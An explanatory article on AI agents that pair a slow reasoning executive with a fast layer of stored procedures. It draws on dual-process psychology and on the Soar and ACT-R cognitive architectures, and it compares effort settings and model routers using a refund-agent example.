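# AI agents with a slow reasoning executive and a fast layer of stored procedures

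## What the two layers are and where the idea comes from

A two-layer AI agent divides its work between a slow reasoning layer and a fast layer of stored procedures. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by observing, deciding and acting, often through software tools such as a database or a payment service. The slow layer, called the executive, reasons about goals, plans, exceptions and new situations. The fast layer acts without extended reasoning by running code, making a choice in one pass through a small model, or following a learned control policy. Both layers read and write a small working memory that holds current goals, facts and intermediate results. The idea draws on decades-old psychological theories of two kinds of thinking, and its practical motive is that large AI models are slow and expensive to run.

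Suppose a shop sets up an agent to handle refund requests. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) The first message comes from a customer whose kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The agent has no routine for this, so the executive works out what to do. It looks up the order, finds the refund policy, and checks that the delivery, 12 days ago, falls within the 30-day limit. It considers asking for a photograph but decides not to trouble the customer over a £35 kettle. Then it issues the refund and writes a reply. Along the way it puts the order number, delivery date, price and complaint into working memory, because later steps depend on them. This takes nine calls to a large language model and about 40 seconds.

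By the hundredth cracked kettle, the agent has a stored procedure, a saved way of doing a recurring task without fresh reasoning. Here it is a short script. A small classifier labels the message "damaged on arrival". The script then fetches the order, checks the date against the limit and the price against a £50 ceiling, pays, and fills in a standard reply, all in under a second. It writes the same entries to working memory as the executive did, so if the customer adds that the kettle scalded someone, and no label fits, the executive can take over with the facts already recorded. Passing control from one layer to the other is called a hand-off.

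### Dual-process theory

Psychologists had proposed many versions of the split before common names for it took hold. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, listed twelve of them in a table and gave the two sides the deliberately neutral labels System 1 and System 2, which Stanovich had introduced a year earlier. They describe System 1 as automatic, largely unconscious and needing little computing capacity, and System 2 as controlled and analytic.

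The labels reached a wide public through the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the book, contrasts a photograph of an angry woman with the problem 17 × 24. Anyone who looks at the photograph knows at once that she is angry. Working out the product takes a series of steps, with partial results to hold in mind, and the pupils widen during the effort. Kahneman says System 2 comes in when System 1 has no answer, when something surprising happens, or when a person is about to make a mistake. Practice can move a skill from System 2 to System 1, which is why strong moves simply occur to a chess master. In his talk *Two Systems in the Mind* (2012), Kahneman describes System 2 as "the executive control of what we think and what we do", which is close to what "executive" means for agents. He also insists that the two systems are fictitious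 characters with no separate locations in the brain, a shorthand for two sorts of mental activity.

Evans and Stanovich, who developed the theory, define its two types of mental process in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, without input from higher control. A Type 2 process needs working memory and supports "cognitive decoupling", the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one takes to be true. People need decoupling to try out an action in thought before taking it. The refund executive does something of the kind when it considers what a demand for a photograph would achieve, and the script has no step for doing so. AI designers tend to borrow the popular version of the theory, in which System 1 is fast and System 2 is slow, but Evans and Stanovich treat speed, consciousness and getting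 the right answer as features that tend to accompany a type without defining it. They also went back to the term "Type" because "System" wrongly suggests that the head contains exactly two systems.

Much of the evidence about working memory comes from experiments that interfere with it. In one task, people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Evans and Stanovich report that 71% accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion (some addictive things are not cigarettes), while only 56% accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable one (some vitamin tablets are not nutritional). When experimenters hurry people or give them something else to remember, their answers become less logically accurate and more influenced by belief. The answers shift towards the intuitive default, whereas a load that only made the task harder would be expected to produce more random errors.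 Critics reply that a single system with conflicting rules could produce the same results, and that the features attributed to each type of thinking do not reliably occur together.

The theories also disagree about how the two types combine. In some, both run at once and any conflict is resolved afterward. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would always have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use on every decision. Like Kahneman, they prefer a "default-interventionist" theory, in which Type 1 processing supplies a default response and Type 2 reasoning may step in. The refund agent works this way and has the same weakness. People are less likely to rethink an answer that feels right, and on some tasks that feeling is unrelated to accuracy. The corresponding property in AI is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often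 it is right. A classifier that is confidently wrong about a message will never trigger a hand-off.

Evans and Stanovich point out that Type 1 responses do well in a benign environment, where familiar cues are useful guides, but badly in a hostile one. In a hostile environment, other people have noticed which cues trigger the response and arrange them to their own advantage, as advertisers do. A shop's script faces this problem once a customer learns that writing "cracked on arrival" gets them money without a photograph.

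### Norman and Shallice's model

The experiments behind dual-process theory are mostly about reasoning puzzles. For an account of how practised routines compete to control what a person does, the closer ancestor of two-layer agents is a model that Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, proposed. Its basic unit is the schema, a stored routine for some action. Setting out to drive activates a driving schema, which activates schemas for steering, braking and overtaking. Each active schema carries one number, its activation value, and takes control of action when that number passes a threshold. The number depends on several influences:

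- activation from the schema above it
- how well the present situation matches its trigger conditions
- longer-term motivation
- inhibition from rival schemas, for instance those that need the same hand
- deliberate attention, where there is any

Norman and Shallice call the competition contention scheduling. In routine behaviour it does the whole job, and attention plays no part.

Deliberate attention comes from a supervisory mechanism of limited capacity. The mechanism can only raise the activation of some schemas and lower that of others, and the usual competition among schemas still determines which action is taken. Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that require this mechanism, and the refund agent could face a version of each.

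| When people need supervision | An invented counterpart for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Planning or decision-making | A customer returns half of a discounted bundle, and no procedure splits the price |
| Troubleshooting | The payment service fails halfway through a refund |
| Novel or poorly learned sequences | The shop starts selling gift cards |
| Danger or technical difficulty | The message mentions an injury |
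| Overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation | The request looks like every other cracked kettle, but it is this customer's fifth |

Supervision is slow, and it forces actions that could have run in parallel to run one at a time. Norman and Shallice add that deliberate control can make a practised skill less smooth, because each small unit of the skill then requires attention in turn.

Too little supervisory control produces characteristic errors. The psychologist William James described a person who went to the bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed and ready for bed. This is a capture error, in which a frequent routine takes over from a less frequent one that resembles it. Norman and Shallice also compare the supervisory mechanism with the frontal lobes. Patients with frontal damage often go on sorting cards by an old rule after the examiner has told them it is wrong,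 yet they are also unusually distractible. The loss of the supervisory mechanism would explain both symptoms. Without its bias, a schema that is clearly strongest stays in control, and when several are about equally strong, control shifts between them.

Norman and Shallice's schemas all check their trigger conditions against a common "trigger data base", much as the refund script checks the facts of a case in the shared store. In this respect their model resembles an agent more closely than dual-process theory does, since Evans and Stanovich hold that only Type 2 thinking requires working memory. Norman and Shallice's supervisor, however, only biases the competition between schemas, whereas the refund executive takes the case over and acts on it.

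### Habits and the devaluation test

A stored procedure can keep running after its result has stopped being useful, and animals do something similar. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* sets out two criteria for calling an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the animal must want that outcome when it chooses. A habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is currently worth. While an animal still wants the food it is working for, the two look the same from outside. Psychologists tell them apart with the devaluation test, which makes the food unwanted and checks whether the animal keeps responding.

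In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, a reward became available at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds. Some mice practised on this schedule for two days and others for seven. Each mouse was then tested twice, once after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had worked for and once after the same access to the other flavour, to control for the effect of being full. During each ten-minute test the lever gave no reward, so the mice had only their earlier learning to go on. The mice with two days of practice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other one. The mice with seven days pressed about equally in both tests.

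In a second test, the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but any press of the lever restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others, so they got fewer rewards. The study used only 27 mice, but *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* describes the same pattern in earlier work on rats.

The two modes of control depend on different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. *Motivational control of habits* links goal-directed action to the prefrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum (the caudate nucleus in primates), and habit to a loop through the sensorimotor cortex that includes the dorsolateral striatum (the putamen). Interventions in animals support this division. According to *Goal-directed and habitual control*, animals with an inactivated dorsomedial striatum ignore devaluation. When Manusky and colleagues inhibited the dorsolateral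 striatum in overtrained mice, the mice became sensitive to devaluation again. This suggests that the mice had never lost their knowledge of the outcome, but the habit had been triggering the action before that knowledge could affect it.

The refund script would fail a devaluation test. If the kettle's maker began to supply free replacement lids, the shop would rather send a lid than refund £35. An executive that read the new policy would send a lid at the next request, but the script would keep issuing refunds until someone edited it or the agent checked the current goal before running it. Stored procedures most resemble the habit part of Type 1 processing, which also includes emotional responses and innate abilities that have no obvious counterpart in a refund script.

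### Language-model agents and the cost of reasoning at every step

In many current designs, the executive is a large language model, a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model can only produce text, so a surrounding program turns it into an agent by running a loop. The program sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a tool's name and inputs, for example the order lookup and an order number. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.

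Every turn of that loop takes time because the model generates tokens one after another, and a model that reasons before acting may write hundreds or thousands of them before it names a tool. Turns cannot overlap if each depends on the result of the last. The input also grows as the record of earlier turns gets longer. Suppose, again for illustration, that the instructions and tool descriptions fill 3,000 tokens and that each turn adds 500. Over the nine calls of the first refund, the input rises from 3,000 tokens to 7,000, and the model processes 45,000 input tokens in all. Caching reduces the computation for the repeated input, but the model must still process the new tokens, and each turn still takes time.

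Many of these calls involve a small, closed question, such as which of five tools to use or how urgent a message is on a scale from 1 to 5. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, Roitman (2026) estimates that a large language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds to make such a decision, while a specialised model takes 10 to 70 milliseconds on comparable hardware. The large model can also cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. Roitman warns that these rough ranges shift with model size, input length and hardware, but even the fastest large model in the range takes about seven times as long as the slowest specialised one. Roitman calls large language models System 2 machines because they work token by token. Working this way is not enough to meet Evans and Stanovich's definition, which treats slowness as only a correlate of Type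 2 thinking.

Some further terms come from older AI programs, from language-model products and from robotics:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | A theory of the fixed structure of a mind, written as a program that can run; Soar and ACT-R are two well-known ones |
| Production rule | An if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the contents of working memory |
| Impasse | In Soar, the state in which available knowledge does not settle what to do next |
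| Compilation | Turning a reasoned solution into a stored procedure, as with the refund script; "chunking" in Soar and "production compilation" in ACT-R |
| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a language-model agent loads for a kind of task |
| Vision-language-action model | A model that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot movements |

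## How Soar and ACT-R turn problem solving into stored procedures

A programmer can write the refund script for the hundredth kettle, but Soar and ACT-R, the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures, can produce such procedures themselves by compiling their own problem solving into rules. Programmers have used Soar since 1983, according to the manual's opening chapter, *Introduction*, and they use it mostly to build AI agents. Psychologists use ACT-R mostly to model people, including how many milliseconds they take to respond.

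In Soar, a "chunk" is a rule the system has learned from its own problem solving, whereas in ACT-R it is an item of factual memory, such as "three plus four is seven". Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, uses ACT-R's meaning for both systems. The terms "learned rules" and "facts" are safer, with "chunking" kept for Soar's learning process.

### Soar's decision cycle and its impasses

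Soar's working memory is a network of symbols. A production rule that matches part of it is not itself a choice of action. The unit of choice is the operator, which might be adding two numbers, recalling a fact or paying a refund. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that Soar spreads what it knows about an operator over separate rules. Some propose the operator, some compare it with its rivals, and some carry it out. They take effect over a repeating cycle:

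1. **Input.** New information from perception and long-term memory enters working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** All the matching rules fire in parallel, and firing continues until no new rule matches. These rules draw conclusions ("this request is in time"), propose operators and create preferences ("paying is better than asking for a photograph"). If the facts change so that a rule no longer matches, Soar withdraws whatever that rule added.
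3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure works through the preferences and picks one operator.
4. **Application.** Rules for that operator change working memory or create a command to the outside world. These changes stay.
5. **Output.** The commands go out, and the cycle starts again.

Soar reaches an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, when its preferences don't decide between several available operators, or when it has selected an operator but has no rule to carry it out. Laird writes that many AI systems stop or choose at random at this point, whereas Soar opens a substate, a fresh workspace linked to the original state. From there, rules can read everything in the original state, and they can propose and select operators without disturbing it. If Soar also lacks the knowledge to proceed in the substate, it reaches another impasse and opens another substate below it.

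The substate ends as soon as a decision above it becomes possible, even if the reasoning has not finished. In Laird's example, a robot is working out which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. The proposals for the missing blocks disappear, and the robot selects the one remaining operator.

Suppose Soar is handling the first cracked kettle, and working memory already holds the complaint, the delivery date (12 days ago), the price (£35) and the shop's two limits (30 days and £50). Rules propose two operators, paying the refund and asking for a photograph. No rule ranks them, so they tie. In the substate, one operator compares the date with the 30-day limit and notes that the request is in time. Another compares the price with the £50 limit and notes that the item is cheap. Another rule then fires, making paying preferable to asking because the request is in time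 and the item is cheap. This preference concerns operators in the original state, so it counts as a result of the substate and breaks the tie. Soar selects the refund and deletes the substate along with its notes.

### How chunking saves a rule

*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented chunking as a general mechanism for acquiring rules from the pursuit of goals. As soon as a substate produces a result, Soar traces back from the rule that produced it to the working-memory items that rule tested. Items that belong to the original state become conditions of a new rule. If an item arose inside the substate, Soar traces back through the rule that created it in the same way. When nothing is left to trace, the collected conditions form the "if" part of the new rule and the result forms the "then" part.

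In the kettle case, the trace begins at the preference for paying. The rule that created this preference tested "in time" and "cheap", both created in the substate. The steps that produced those two results tested the delivery date, the 30-day limit, the price and the £50 ceiling, which all belong to the original state. The customer's name was also in working memory, but no rule on the path tested it, so Soar leaves it out. Soar then replaces specific values with variables wherever the reasoning did not depend on them. The resulting rule is roughly: if paying and asking for a photograph are both on offer for a damaged item, the delivery is within the limit, and the price is under the ceiling, prefer paying.

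At the next request, this rule fires during elaboration, no tie arises, and the choice takes one cycle. The rule also covers a £20 toaster that arrived four days ago. Because the limit is a variable, the rule would still work if the shop cut the limit to 14 days. If some rule proposed sending one of the free replacement lids, a new tie would arise and the agent would have to reason again, because the learned preference ranks paying above a photograph but not above a lid.

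This degree of generality is fairly recent. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, another chapter of the Soar manual, compares two versions of Soar on the same arithmetic agent. The agent learned 1,263 rules with particular digits built into them under version 9.4, but only eight rules under version 9.6. The older version recorded only the values each rule matched, while the newer one also records why they matched, for instance that one digit had to be smaller than another.

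A learned rule is correct, by the manual's definition, if it gives exactly the result that the substate would have given without it. There are several ways to miss that standard, and two of them would worry a shop:

- **Recalled facts.** Suppose the agent had fetched the 30-day limit from long-term memory while already in the substate. Soar would treat the limit as local, so the new rule would have no condition for it and might pay for a kettle delivered 90 days ago. Even a rule that was right when Soar saved it can become wrong if the recalled fact later changes.
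- **Missing evidence.** Suppose the substate settled on paying because it had turned up no earlier claim from this customer. Soar has no general way to state why something was absent from a substate, and by default it ignores such tests. The saved rule may therefore pay without the check.

Soar does not save a rule if the substate chose an operator at random or by learned numerical values, because the same reasoning might come out differently next time. Chunking, the process that saves these rules, is off unless the programmer turns it on.

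### ACT-R's buffers and its one rule at a time

ACT-R consists of modules that work in parallel. Separate modules handle vision, control the hands, retrieve facts and track the current goal. Each module makes its results available in a buffer that holds a single fact. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004) compare this to a person who sees a whole scene but is aware only of the object they are attending to.

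ACT-R's production rules can test only the contents of its buffers. In each cycle, ACT-R finds the rules whose conditions match the buffers, selects one and fires it, which changes a buffer or sends a request to a module. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Anderson and colleagues attribute rule matching to the striatum, the brain structure that researchers disrupted in the habit experiments in mice.

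In Laird's comparison, ACT-R differs from Soar mainly in the size of its working memory. Soar's working memory can grow without limit, whereas an ACT-R model has a fixed set of buffers and must repeatedly store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them. ACT-R's speed therefore depends heavily on how quickly it can retrieve a fact.

### Activation and retrieval time

Every fact $i$ in ACT-R has an activation $A_i$, a number that reflects how likely the fact is to be useful now:

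$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

The base level $B_i$ depends on the fact's history, and the sum depends on the present goal. Each element $j$ of the goal, such as "kettle", passes activation to the facts associated with it. The weights $W_j$ divide attention equally among the elements. The strength of association $S_{ji}$ is $S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$, where $S$ is a constant and $\text{fan}_j$ is the number of facts linked to element $j$. An element linked to many facts therefore passes less activation to each one.

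The base level rises with use and decays with time:

$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k^{-d}\right)$$

Here $t_k$ is the time since the $k$th use. The decay rate $d$ is usually 0.5, and in that case, as Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, writes it out, each use contributes one over the square root of its age. Activation then determines both the chance of retrieving the fact and the time it takes:

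$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A_i - \tau)/s}} \qquad\qquad T_i = F e^{-A_i}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the activation at which retrieval succeeds half the time, $s$ sets the amount of noise, and $F$ scales the result to seconds.

Suppose a refund model used the fact "a damaged kettle gets a refund" 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago (illustrative figures again). Those uses contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.8, with a logarithm of −0.22. The goal contains "damaged", which is linked to three facts, and "kettle", which is linked to one. With $S = 2$ and a weight of one half each, the two words add 1.45, so the activation is 1.23. Anderson and colleagues set $F$ to 1 second, $\tau$ to 1 and $s$ to 0.4 in a model of a radar task. With those settings, retrieval takes 0.29 seconds and succeeds about 64% of the time. If further practice doubled the sum from 0.8 to 1.6, the retrieval time would halve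 and the success rate would rise to 91%.

### Production compilation and why a new rule starts at the bottom

Several rules may match the buffers at once, and ACT-R chooses between them by utility. In the 2004 version the utility of rule $i$ is

$$U_i = P_i G - C_i$$

where $P_i$ is the estimated probability of reaching the goal after using the rule (not the retrieval probability above), $G$ is the value of the goal, and $C_i$ is the expected cost, usually in time. Random noise then makes the choice probabilistic:

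$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{U_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/t}}$$

With the typical noise setting of $t = 0.5$, ACT-R selects the higher-utility rule 88% of the time when choosing between two rules whose utilities differ by one point.

Later versions learn utility directly from reward. The course page *Introduction to ACT-R* gives the current form:

$$U \leftarrow U + a\,(R - \Delta t - U)$$

When a reward $R$ arrives, the utility of every rule that fired recently moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards a target, which is $R$ minus the time $\Delta t$ in seconds since the rule fired. A rule with a utility of 4 that fired two seconds before a reward of 10 has a target of 8, so with $a = 0.2$ its utility rises to 4.8. A rule that fired five seconds before the same reward has a target of only 5. Rules on a quick route to the reward therefore end up with higher utilities than rules on a slow one.

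Compilation takes two rules that have fired in succession and builds one rule with the effect of both. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with a memory test in which a person has learned to answer "vanilla" with 7. The first rule responds to a word on the screen by requesting the paired number from memory, and the second types the number that is retrieved. The merged rule has the retrieved fact built in, so it types 7 in response to "vanilla" without a memory retrieval.

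The refund decision changes in the same way. Before practice, one rule matches a complaint about a damaged kettle and requests the policy (50 milliseconds), memory retrieves it (290 milliseconds), and a second rule applies it and issues the refund (50 milliseconds). After practice, a single rule issues refunds for damaged kettles in 50 milliseconds. Unlike Soar's rule, this one applies only to kettles, so toasters need a separate rule. It also no longer retrieves the policy, so if the shop replaced refunds with free lids, ACT-R would keep selecting this rule until poor results had lowered its utility.

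ACT-R cannot compile two rules into one when the first has the visual system read a word and the second acts on the result. Merging them would leave the model, in Anderson and colleagues' phrase, "hallucinating the identity of the word". Likewise, a refund agent's stored procedure must still look up the order, because the delivery date is different each time.

A merged rule comes from a single episode, and that episode may have included a slip of memory. ACT-R therefore gives a new rule a starting estimate of zero for its chance of success, which keeps it from being chosen. Whenever the two parent rules fire again and produce the same merged rule, the estimate $\theta$ moves towards the success rate $P$ of the first parent:

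$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + a\,(P - \theta)$$

Anderson and colleagues found that 0.05 worked for $a$, though they had limited experience with the mechanism. At that rate, the estimate moves halfway to its target after 14 repetitions and nine tenths of the way after 45. A similar process adjusts the rule's estimated cost. Eventually the new rule is tried because of random noise in rule selection, and from then on its own results affect its estimates. If it succeeds as often as its parents and takes less time, it replaces them. A rule created by a mistake is seldom re-created, so its estimate stays near zero.

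Unlike ACT-R, Soar can use a rule as soon as it learns it. Kennedy and Trafton (2007), in *Long-Term Symbolic Learning*, measured the difference by giving both systems a long series of puzzles with three named blocks, each solvable in one move. There are 30 possible puzzles of this kind.

| | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Problem on which the last new rule appeared | 15 | 1,751 |
| Rules learned | 8 | 34 to 37 |
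| Learned rules used in a typical long run | 4 | 26 |

ACT-R first tried legal moves at random, then recalled moves that had worked, and finally used compiled rules without recalling anything. Soar went straight from working out a move to using a learned rule. Part of this difference comes from how Kennedy and Trafton built the ACT-R model. They wrote its rules in terms of particular blocks and left out a newer feature that allows more general rules.

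### One procedural memory for slow and fast behaviour

Unlike the refund agent, which keeps its executive and its fast layer in separate programs, Soar and ACT-R have no separate executive, and neither passes a finished procedure from one module to another. When Soar deliberates in a substate, it uses the same rules and decision procedure as when it acts from practice. Laird contrasts this with architectures that have a special module for reasoning about reasoning. In ACT-R, deliberation is a long chain of rule firings and retrievals, which practice shortens.

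Soar's rules match in substates as well as in the original state, so Soar can use anything it has learned in later deliberation. For example, a rule about cheap damaged items could help with a bundle in which one item arrived broken. The refund agent's executive can use the kettle script in this way only if somebody has given it the script as a tool.

The trigger for slow thinking also differs. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, a 2026 review of what modern agents took from these systems, describes how Soar, after operator selection, either applies the operator or enters an impasse. Soar enters an impasse when its preferences don't settle the choice, so it doesn't need the confidence threshold that someone has to set for the refund classifier. But an over-general rule also settles the choice, which prevents the impasse that would have exposed the rule, just as a confidently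 wrong classifier prevents a hand-off.

Laird finds it too simple to equate Soar's substates with System 2 and everything else with System 1. Kahneman, for example, counts reading a billboard as System 1, but in Soar it would take several decisions and several retrievals from long-term memory.

Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed the Common Model of Cognition in 2017, based on what Soar and ACT-R share. It has perception, movement, a working memory, a memory for facts and a memory for procedures, and almost all communication between them goes through working memory. Planning and reflection have no modules of their own and must arise from sequences of simple cycles. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) extends the idea to people's control of their own attention and emotions, proposing that this control also becomes automatic through practice.

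CLARION, developed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, has a bottom level of neural networks that hold implicit knowledge and a top level of explicit rules. It chooses actions by combining recommendations from both levels. CLARION can also learn in the opposite direction from compilation. When an action chosen by the bottom level succeeds, CLARION can extract an explicit rule from it, then widen or narrow the rule as more results come in. Some recent agents combine these approaches by attaching an outside reasoner to Soar. *CogRec* (2025), for example, describes a recommender that consults a language model when it reaches an impasse and stores the answer as a rule through chunking.

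### Fitting human practice

With practice, people's speed at a task improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly, a pattern psychologists call the power law of practice. Kennedy and Trafton report that both Soar and ACT-R have reproduced it, though Soar's results are counted in decisions and ACT-R's are predicted times in milliseconds.

For ACT-R, the law follows from the activation equations. After $n$ evenly spread uses, the base level is about $0.5 \ln n$ plus a constant, so retrieval time is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and four times as much practice halves it. Anderson and colleagues tested this on an experiment by Pirolli and Anderson in which participants practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. Participants were slower when the person or place appeared in three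 sentences, as the fan term predicts, and they became faster with practice. Times computed from the activation equations correlated at 0.986 with the measured times. The fit had two free parameters, a fixed 597 milliseconds for reading and responding and a scale factor of 890 milliseconds, but the correlation does not depend on either.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit to existing data is weaker evidence than a prediction. In their more demanding test, 16 people identified aircraft in a simplified naval radar task over two days. On average, they identified 12.1 aircraft in the first six-minute session and 30.4 in the last, out of a possible 32. The model began with the task's instructions stored as facts, along with general rules for following instructions. Compilation then turned the instructions into task-specific rules. Anderson and colleagues estimated only two parameters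 from the data.

The keystroke for saving an identification illustrates how the model became faster. At first, the model retrieved an instruction to find "Save" on the menu and tried to recall where it was, but the attempt failed after 368 milliseconds. It then retrieved instructions for searching the menu, read the label and pressed the key. By the end it pressed the key directly, and its interval since the previous keystroke had fallen from 1.738 seconds to 0.300. The human curves had much the same shape, although the match was not perfect. Unlike the participants, the model never forgot an instruction.

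Practice also changes how well people can do two things at once. In an experiment by Schumacher and colleagues, people trained separately on naming the pitch of a tone and on pressing a key for the position of a signal. Naming the pitch took 445 milliseconds alone and 456 when the tone and the signal came together. Pressing the key took 279 milliseconds alone and 283 together. This small slowdown is compatible with ACT-R's limit of firing one rule at a time, because each practised task needs just one rule and the tone takes longer to detect than the position, so the two rules seldom need to fire in the same 50 milliseconds.

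Soar learns too quickly to match people well. Laird notes that models that closely fit human skill learning have needed a modified Soar that must learn a rule several times before it can use it.

### The utility problem

A system that keeps adding rules can end up slower than it was before it learned anything. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) define this as the utility problem in *Learning Efficient Rules by Maintaining the Explanation Structure*. "Utility" here means the usefulness of learning as a whole, not the number attached to an ACT-R rule. Kennedy and Trafton list AI systems that ran into trouble after 9, 20, 52 and 100 problems.

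Learned rules can slow the system down because it has to find out which ones apply. More rules mean more conditions to check, and even a single rule can take a long time. Suppose a learned rule has four conditions, each of which can match any of a customer's 20 past orders. The system may have to consider 160,000 combinations to decide whether the rule applies. In 1990 Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found such rules in Soar, where they slowed matching exponentially, and called them "expensive chunks".

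To fix this, they restricted what a rule's conditions could express. Each rule then took less computation to match, but in the worst case Soar needed exponentially more rules to hold the same knowledge. In 1995, Doorenbos made the matching procedure itself much faster, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Another approach starts from the idea that if the original problem solving took a manageable amount of computation, a rule that summarises it should too. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* traces, step by step, how Soar converts reasoning into a rule, and attributes all the extra computation to information that the learning process discards. A modified algorithm keeps that information, so that using a rule cannot take more computation than the problem solving it replaces.

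Forgetting learned rules can also improve performance. Markovitch and Scott trained a system on 5,000 problems and then deleted its learned rules at random. Performance improved until about 90% of them were gone. Kennedy and De Jong removed only the rules that a Soar system had not used for longer than a set time, and the system ran faster. Soar can now forget rarely used rules in a similar way. Laird reports that in current versions the overhead of creating a rule is minimal compared with the time it saves, and that agents have kept up with real time while holding millions of rules and facts.

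Kennedy and Trafton hoped that ACT-R would not slow down as it learned, since people do not seem to. But it slowed down too, and in every long run of the blocks puzzles it eventually froze, after 340 problems on a small Macintosh and more than 32,000 on a larger PC. The same thing happened on a counting task where ACT-R learned no rules, so the learned rules were not the cause. One cause was a programming fault that left the names of temporary facts in memory. The other was the base-level equation, which in its full form needs the time of every past use of every fact. Kennedy and Trafton cleared out the names and switched to an approximation that keeps exact times for only the most recent uses. ACT-R then completed 1,000 blocks puzzles.

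## Deciding whether to split the agent and which steps the fast layer takes

Soar and ACT-R each use one set of mechanisms for both slow and fast behaviour. A language-model agent can do something similar with a single large model that reasons more about hard requests and less about easy ones, which is the simplest alternative to adding a second layer. Splitting the agent is worthwhile only if it works enough better than the single model to justify writing another program, running another model and risking errors in the hand-off.

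### One model with adjustable effort

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models with an effort setting. The *Effort* page of Anthropic's Claude documentation lists five levels, from "low" to "max". The setting affects everything the model generates, including tool calls, so an agent at low effort also tends to make fewer of them. A Claude model at low effort still reasons about a sufficiently hard problem, because the setting is not a fixed budget. OpenAI says its models also adjust their reasoning to the problem. Their effort levels can run from "none" to "max", though GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none".

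Tuning this setting can save a lot in customer support. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes an automated search over models, effort levels and prompts for a support agent. The search started with Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort and ended with Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, at low effort, with clearer rules about routing and refund limits in the prompt. On tickets that the search had not used, the final version scored 90.5% against 78.6% for the original, at about a fifth of the cost (roughly 1 cent per ticket). There were only 14 such tickets, and Anthropic, which published the result, sells both models.

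Caching can save as much again without changing the model's behaviour. The nine-call refund described earlier uses 45,000 input tokens, 38,000 of which the model has already processed. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and new ones cost a quarter more than normal because they have to be stored, caching cuts the input bill by 72%. Martin reports a 73% cut for a simulated shop in the benchmark tau2-bench, with no change in the pass rate.

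Raising a model's reasoning effort can lose successes as well as add them. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several effort levels on two sets of exam questions and two sets of agent tasks. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight that it had solved before. Some of those losses may be chance, since each agent task ran only once per level. The waste on easy tasks is clearer. Among tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off can also raise costs. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

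Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest level and moving up only if a check shows that the attempt failed. This matched or beat the highest level on every model and benchmark, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. The method requires a check, which programming tasks often provide in the form of tests. A shop, however, may discover that a refund was wrong only after paying it.

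An agent can also vary its reasoning effort from step to step. *ARES* (2026) describes a small model that predicts the lowest sufficient effort for each step of a task. This cut reasoning tokens by up to 52.7% with little loss of success, whereas using low effort at every step lowered success considerably. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) avoids the extra model by training the agent's own model to choose how deeply to reason. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, this model succeeded 92.5% of the time using about 1,700 tokens, compared with 86.5% and about 4,600 tokens for a version that always reasoned at the deepest level.

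### Model routers

A model router chooses between models instead of effort levels, sending easy requests to a cheap one. The savings depend heavily on the requests. RouteLLM, an early router, chose between GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that RouteLLM reduced costs 3.66-fold on a conversation benchmark, 1.49-fold on school mathematics and 1.41-fold on exam questions from many subjects.

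A router also has to beat using one good model for everything, and several do not. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), the best routers matched GPT-5, the strongest single model in the comparison, at up to 31.7% lower cost. The commercial router OpenRouter did 24.7% worse than GPT-5. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculates that a perfect router, given advance information about which model would succeed, could match the best single model at 85% lower cost. The two studies used different models, but the gap between the 31.7% and 85% savings suggests that it is hard to predict from a request alone which model will succeed.

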